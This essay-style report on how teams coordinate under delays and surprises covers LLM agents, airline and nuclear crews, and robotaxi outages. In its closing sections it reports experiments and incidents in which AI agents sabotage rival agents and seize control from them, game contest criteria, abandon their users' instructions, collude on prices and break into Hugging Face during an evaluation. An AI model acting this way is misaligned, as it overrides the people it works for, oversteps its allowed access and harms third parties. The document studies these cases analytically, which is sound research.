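Delay harms cooperation differently when the partners' interests conflict. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) studied two copies of either GPT-5 mini or Claude Sonnet 4 playing a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 simulated seconds. Each copy could switch between cooperating and defecting every second, but a switch took effect, and became visible to the partner, only after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The researchers ran ten trials at each delay and measured cooperation in the last 20 seconds.

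Mutual cooperation was most common without any delay. It dropped sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues argue that a moderate delay makes defecting more attractive because retaliation is no longer immediate, so the two sides start to exploit each other in turn. In one trial, an agent noticed that its partner had not retaliated, took this for patience and defected. A very long delay makes defecting even more tempting, they argue, but each reply takes so long that fewer of these chains of exploitation develop.

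The recovery may be partly due to the design. The agents saw only the last 15 seconds of history. With a 20-second delay, a defection had dropped out of that history before any retaliation for it arrived, so neither agent could easily connect the two. A 60-second trial also allows very few replies at that delay. However, the researchers produced a similar U-shape with a much simpler simulation, in which players usually copied their partner's last move and otherwise defected more often as the delay grew.

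The prompts also gave both agents the same agreeable, careless and anxious personality, and told them to maximise their own reward. The results therefore provide little evidence of how common such exploitation would be among robots with a shared goal. They are still a good reason to test several delays, since a drill with only the longest delay could miss the worst case.

The language-model tests differ a great deal in how they represent time.

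| Test | What limits the agents' time | Do interests conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | An enforced time budget, including simulated speaking time | Partly |
| Yang and colleagues, on-screen agents | A real clock, but no deadline | No |
| Yang and colleagues, text models | Simulated seconds, with no deadline | No |
| Nishimoto and colleagues | Simulated delays in a 60-second game | Partly |
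| Silva and Macharet | A limit of 60 steps, with urgency only as a label | No |

None of them sets a hard deadline for partners who want the same thing and must choose between a convention and a check. An inexpensive first step would be to run Cat and Dog with language models while raising the cost of the wall from 5 to 12. A model given no information about Bob should keep removing the wall until the cost reaches 9, and bail at higher costs. A model with reason to estimate q at 0.6 should switch to the light once the cost passes 8.

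### Human crews when something goes wrong

One of the studies that observed human crews during surprises in simulators is unusually good evidence for transfer. Foushee and colleagues (1986), in *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, had 20 airline crews fly a realistic simulated trip that included ordinary flying and an unexpected mechanical fault that gave them a great deal to do. Half of the crews flew it two to three hours after finishing three days of intensive short flights. The other half had been off duty for at least three days.

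The first group was more tired, but its members talked to each other more, and an expert observer rated its performance significantly better on several aspects of safety. According to NASA's researchers, quoted on the blog Isegoria, most of the tired crews had just spent those three days flying together, while most of the rested crews had not flown together recently. When the researchers reanalysed their data, whether a crew had recently flown together mattered far more than fatigue.

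Three days of routine work together seem to have helped crews deal with an unexpected fault. The tired crews had also flown recently, so some of the benefit may have come from practice. Pilots train for mechanical trouble, so the fault was a surprise mainly in its timing. It was a fairly mild situation shift with a familiar partner. If a reserve pilot had replaced the captain that morning, the crew would have lost whatever advantage came from knowing each other.

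Most airline crews have little shared history. Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996) explain in *Crew resource management* that airlines usually put a crew together for a short time and then split it up, whereas some military units keep the same people together indefinitely. Airlines can do this because pilots learn the same written procedures. These conventions are shared across the profession, so a new crew can rely on them from the start.

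Good teamwork may look different in routine flying and in trouble. *Team Adaptiveness in Dynamic Contexts* (Lei, Waller and colleagues, 2016) compared the two using airline crews in a flight simulator. Different features of crew interaction went with good performance in routine and nonroutine situations. An inspector who learned from ordinary flights what a good crew sounds like might therefore pick the wrong crew for an emergency. Waller's earlier study of flight crews (1999) found that timing mattered, specifically how soon a crew changed its priorities and redistributed the work after an unexpected event.

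Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller (2009), in *The Benefits of Flexible Team Interaction During Crises*, studied nuclear power station crews under heavier pressure. They recorded 14 control-room crews (61 licensed operators) during the first 15 minutes of a simulated crisis in a replica of their own control room, and used software to find recurring sequences of behaviour. The crews that performed better had fewer of these patterns, and theirs were shorter, involved fewer people and had less back and forth.

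Kanki and colleagues had given reason to expect the opposite by finding that better aircrews varied their communication less, which favours training everybody to respond in a standard way. When Stachowski's team went back to the recordings, they noticed that weaker crews let the written protocol determine how they understood the event, while stronger crews used it as a tool and also interacted in ways it did not prescribe. Every crew had and used the protocol, so these results are not a reason to throw it away.

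The finding about the number of patterns is statistically weak. If there were no real difference between the groups, a result at least as strong would occur about 8% of the time. All the crews came from one plant. The study also compared crises only with other crises, so it can't show whether the better crews had changed their behaviour or always worked that way.

### Training with disruptions

If routine is a problem because it teaches one pattern of teamwork, trainers could disrupt that pattern on purpose. In *Training adaptive teams*, Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010) compared three ways of training 26 teams to operate a simulated uncrewed aircraft. In procedural training, teams learned a standard way to do the job. In cross-training, members also learned about one another's roles. In perturbation training, the researchers restricted how members could interact, so that the team had to find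 new ways to coordinate. For example, a trainer might close the radio channel that two members normally use.

Each team flew nine missions, three of which tested it in novel situations. Teams with perturbation training did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in the third and gained the most knowledge about teamwork. Procedural training produced the least adaptive teams. The exact ranking is uncertain because each method had only eight or nine teams. But procedural training is the closest of the three to routine work, so its poor results matter for anyone who relies on a routine record.

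*Team coordination dynamics* (2010), a related study from the same researchers, found that mixed teams, whose members had no long history of working together, were more adaptive. This seems to contradict the flight-crew result. Both results could be right if a few days together teach people how their partner works, while a long history also makes the team dependent on one way of doing things. The studies also measured different things, since the aircraft teams faced repeated deliberate roadblocks and the flight crews faced one mechanical fault. The evidence supports keeping a team together if its members will all be present in the emergency. It gives no reason to expect a newly formed team to benefit from its members' routine experience with other people, unless that experience was varied or followed procedures that everyone shares.

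Some AI training methods already resemble perturbation training. State-Blocked Coordination pairs the agent with partners who avoid part of the kitchen, and Gessler and colleagues started agents from positions they would never have reached by habit. In both cases, as with the human teams, disruption improved performance in some conditions that ordinary practice didn't include. An obvious next step is to disrupt timing. Agents could train with late messages, partners who respond slowly and shifting deadlines.

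The comparison is limited because the people in these experiments could already ask questions, notice that a colleague was confused and explain a change of plan. A few disruptions may have been enough to make them use these skills. A network trained from scratch needs millions of examples and may learn to handle only the disruptions it meets in training. Language models probably fall somewhere in between, because they know a lot about teamwork but, as the negotiations showed, don't reliably use that knowledge when time is short.

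Familiarity also works differently for agents than for pilots, who go on learning about each other while they work. An agent whose network is fixed and which stores no record of earlier partners gains nothing from three days with the same partner. An agent that keeps learning can lose its general skill, as Jha and colleagues' agents did after extra practice in one kitchen. A software update can also make a familiar partner's behavior unfamiliar overnight, even though its name and casing stay the same.

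Tests with AI agents can at least avoid the main weakness of the human studies, the small number of crews. The same accident can surprise a control-room crew only once, but a tester can restore an agent to its earlier state and repeat the accident as often as necessary, changing only the partner, the delay or the deadline.

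## Reading the record of systems in use

Unlike tests, real use can provide a long routine record followed by a crisis that nobody staged. However, the company that runs the system usually holds most of the data.

Companies often treat routine operation as a source of skill. Waymo published the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* in December 2025, in response to a blackout in which its robotaxis had blocked traffic in San Francisco. The post describes trust as "earned through every mile we drive and every interaction we have". For coordination, that could mean that agents get better at working with others through daily practice, or that developers find and fix the weaknesses that daily use exposes.

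### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars had a procedure for this. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles from each direction stop and then take turns. Human drivers are supposed to know this convention too. As a fallback, when a car can't determine with enough confidence that it is safe to go, it sends a confirmation request to one of the company's remote operators and waits for a reply.

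Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that some signals were out from noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, and operators took longer to answer. Some cars sat at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or bring them back to their depots.

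Fortune (2025) describes robotaxis that stopped in the middle of intersections, so other drivers had to swerve around them. Some also blocked each other. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars before others, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car apparently needed outside help to continue. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had nothing to do with dark signals. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, and a KQED news report, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), both wrongly reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. There were only 829 cars, so some must have stopped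 more than once.

The city's account is less favourable than Waymo's. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. At about 2:20 p.m., during the hours when Waymo says its cars were coping well with dark signals, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to spend time moving a Waymo car out of the way.

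| Routine arrangement | What happened in the blackout | What Waymo says it changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a dark signal as a four-way stop | Carried over, with more than 7,000 crossings | Cars receive information about regional outages, so they hesitate less |
| Ask an operator when unsure, and wait | Worked for several hours, then produced a backlog | Cars ask less often in a marked blackout area, and staff get an alert when questions about dark signals surge |
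| Answer calls from emergency services | Failed, with one call lasting 53 minutes | More training for hotline staff, and a system for ranking problems by urgency |
| Suspend service and clear the streets | Began about an hour after the surge, and reports of blocked streets continued into the evening | Revised procedures for outages and better staffing for major incidents |

According to Waymo, asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. Those outages were good evidence that a car could cross a dark intersection, but they didn't test what would happen when a large part of the fleet needed help at once. KQED reports that in March 2026 the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty when only a few cars need help. But if all 829 cars in the affected area had asked at once and each answer had taken a minute, the last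 car would have waited about 12 minutes, even with all 70 operators working on San Francisco.

But the total number of crossings doesn't explain the backlog. The 7,000 crossings, spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., come to about 11 a minute, which 70 operators could easily confirm at that speed. Requests may have come in bursts or taken much longer than a minute, or something else may have gone wrong. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and a car without a connection can't get an answer however many operators are free. Smith also raises this possibility, along with poor queue management and cars rejecting the operators' suggestions.

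Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. The city's records confirm the disruption but not its cause, and no regulator seems to have published a formal finding on it. If Waymo is right, the cars' fallback failed because too many of them used it at once. If the phone networks caused the delays, the fallback failed because it needed a connection that the blackout had cut. In either case, the emergency disrupted the fallback as well as the traffic lights.

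At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. City supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED afterwards that the company's support system was adequate for daily operation but not for a disaster.

### Whether repair makes a fleet robust

Waymo's changes illustrate an argument for learning from use that doesn't require the cars to have any general skill. When a weakness shows up in one car, a single update can fix it in every car, whereas human drivers must each learn the lesson themselves. After enough fixes, there might be few situations left that the cars aren't prepared for.

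This depends on how broad each repair is. If Waymo's updates work, the fleet will be prepared for the next blackout of this kind. That is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the cars better at handling situations Waymo hasn't prepared them for. Marking a blackout area helps only in blackouts. The new alert, as Waymo describes it, responds to a surge in questions about dark signals, so it might miss a surge caused by a flood. But extra staff and a hotline that somebody answers would help in almost any emergency.

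Repair also requires the company to act on the warnings it gets. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The same hotline failed again in December, and more severely, after six more months of routine operation.

Several large disruptions followed in 2026. On 31 March, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some cars stalled on overpasses and trapped passengers for up to two hours. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a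 programmed safety stop. But Baidu had still not published the specific cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Observers saw the cars stop, but a lost connection is only one of several possible explanations. The fault may also have begun inside Baidu's system, in which case the cars were not responding to an outside emergency. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a single car with a fault, but a hundred cars stopping together on main roads create an emergency. The same commentary describes a draft national standard that would require cars to cope by themselves when remote help fails.

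Most of Waymo's later problems had new causes. On 4 July 2026, some of its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, several got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Waymo seems to have reacted sooner to the flood than to the blackout. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* includes Waymo's statement that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and reports that the service was paused at around 11 a.m. Waymo may have learned a general lesson about withdrawing early. But storms are forecast, unlike substation fires, and a regulator had just restricted Waymo's permit, which gave it another reason for caution.

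The clearest official finding of the year came on 11 November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents that included three cars entering an active construction closure. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the department's view that such incursions had kept recurring despite corrective action. It was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but they still count against the argument from repair because the company knew about the weakness and had already tried to fix it.

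These cases can't show whether the fleet is becoming more or less robust overall. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Waymo was expanding across 15 cities and its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. A larger fleet will have more failures even if each car is improving, and emergencies that the cars handle well rarely make the news. A fair estimate would need a count of all the unusual situations the fleet encountered, including those that passed without trouble, and a record of how the cars handled each one before anyone fixed anything.

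### Groups of Claude agents

Experiments can show more about the agents themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments with groups of agents running on the company's Claude models. These experiments compare model generations, so they can show whether newer models coordinate better, but not whether everyday use is the reason.

In one experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, and a change took effect once the team merged it into the main version. With 80 agents, the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

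The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. They resemble the timid Alice, whose signals never fail because she never uses the light. Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, merged a large share of its changes while working on shared files, although sharing was fairly low for every model. A manager who tracked only merged changes would not have noticed that Mythos Preview's agents hardly worked together.

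Better merging did not produce better games either. All the games were bad, and it made little difference whether Anthropic assigned roles or put one agent in charge. Keeping to separate files is less of a drawback when the parts of a job are independent. In another experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in open-source software. In comparable parts of the code, they found about as many flaws as agents working alone did with the same amount of computing.

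Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. This tendency would help in the lever game but hurt after Lewis's dropped telephone call, because both people would dial at once.

The same tendency can overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Many of the requests were presumably repeats, so these figures don't show what share of jobs succeeded.

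As in Waymo's account of the blackout, each agent did something that would have been harmless if no other agent had done it. But this was one run of an experiment, and the design of the queue may have contributed to the problem as much as the agents did. A limit on how often each agent could make requests might have prevented the flood.

### Three agents with contradictory instructions

Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. At first, no copy had any indication that the others existed. The copies had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

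With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or were still unsettled when time ran out.

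This arguably shows improving general skill. The agents had no instructions for dealing with a rival, and those that reached a truce often did so after realising that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Such reasoning about a partner could help in many other conflicts.

Mythos 5 also did well in two of Anthropic's other tests. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when that source lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In the other, four agents had some facts in common, and each also had some that the others didn't. In an evacuation, for example, only one robot might have seen that a door is closed. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the better of two options about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is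 worse than chance, because the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong option.

However, the 98% figure leaves out what happened before the truce. In some runs, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 first ended the conflict by force, then reversed their actions and came to an agreement. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly. In an emergency, losing access to a shared system for a few minutes could cause harm before anyone reached an agreement. A more useful score would combine the outcome with the harm done before it was reached.

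A truce between agents may also fail the people who gave the instructions. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to decide which programming language performed best. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its side, and the losing agents abandoned their own users' instructions. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents instead asked a person to step in, which seems better when their instructions conflict.

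The 98% result comes from self-play among three copies of the same model. The copies may find it easy to recognise one another's offers of peace, and the experiment can't show how well Mythos 5 would cooperate with another company's agent. Training may also explain the improvement. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how leading AI companies have begun to train agents to work in groups. If Mythos 5 practised similar conflicts in training, its truces would be better evidence of preparation than of transfer.

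### A simulated town

A simulated economy gives little support to the idea that agents learn general skills from daily experience. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 language-model agents in a copy of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to one another, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could change.

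The paper describes a 12-fold shock in tourist demand, but its main results compare separate two-week runs, some with few tourists throughout and others with many, so they don't show how the town responded to a sudden surge. In the runs with many tourists, business revenue was 4.6 times as high. About 50% more businesses made sales, and each earned about three times as much. Yet total wages were only 3% higher, which could easily be chance, and owners changed about 0.3% of their menu prices in both cases.

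This could be a failure to coordinate, since the owners and workers did not adjust to each other when demand was higher. But it may be due as much to the simulation. Regmi and colleagues accept that the prices were sticky partly by design, and they did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed anything. Real cafés might also keep their menus the same for two weeks, though they would usually need staff to work more hours.

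The agents' attempts to talk to one another are more revealing. Invitations to a conversation failed about 95% to 97% of the time, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations could take place. The researchers chose that limit, but the agents received a readable message about it thousands of times and showed no measurable shift towards doing something else. Apart from the tools for starting, joining and leaving conversations, their tools failed only 4% of the time, so someone who saw only a record of buying and selling would have thought the town was working well.

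Regmi and colleagues also repeated some runs without the agents' memory tools. If the agents had been learning from their daily work, taking away their notes should have made a difference, but it had no detectable effect on any economic outcome. Replacing the underlying model changed every outcome. The memory comparison used only six matched pairs of runs and measured outcomes such as wealth and spending, so it could have missed a modest gain in teamwork. A better memory system might also have helped the agents.

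### When coordination carries over harmfully

Agents can also coordinate in ways their users or the public don't want. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents competed to sell goods. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Identical wholesale costs and identical models may have made this easier than it would be in a real market.

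In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated although they were supposed to work independently. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, contributed to their deference to other agents. Anderson also notes that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat, which would have made them more willing to follow other agents. Redwood Research describes an independent investigation that covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it could not determine how much their training contributed.
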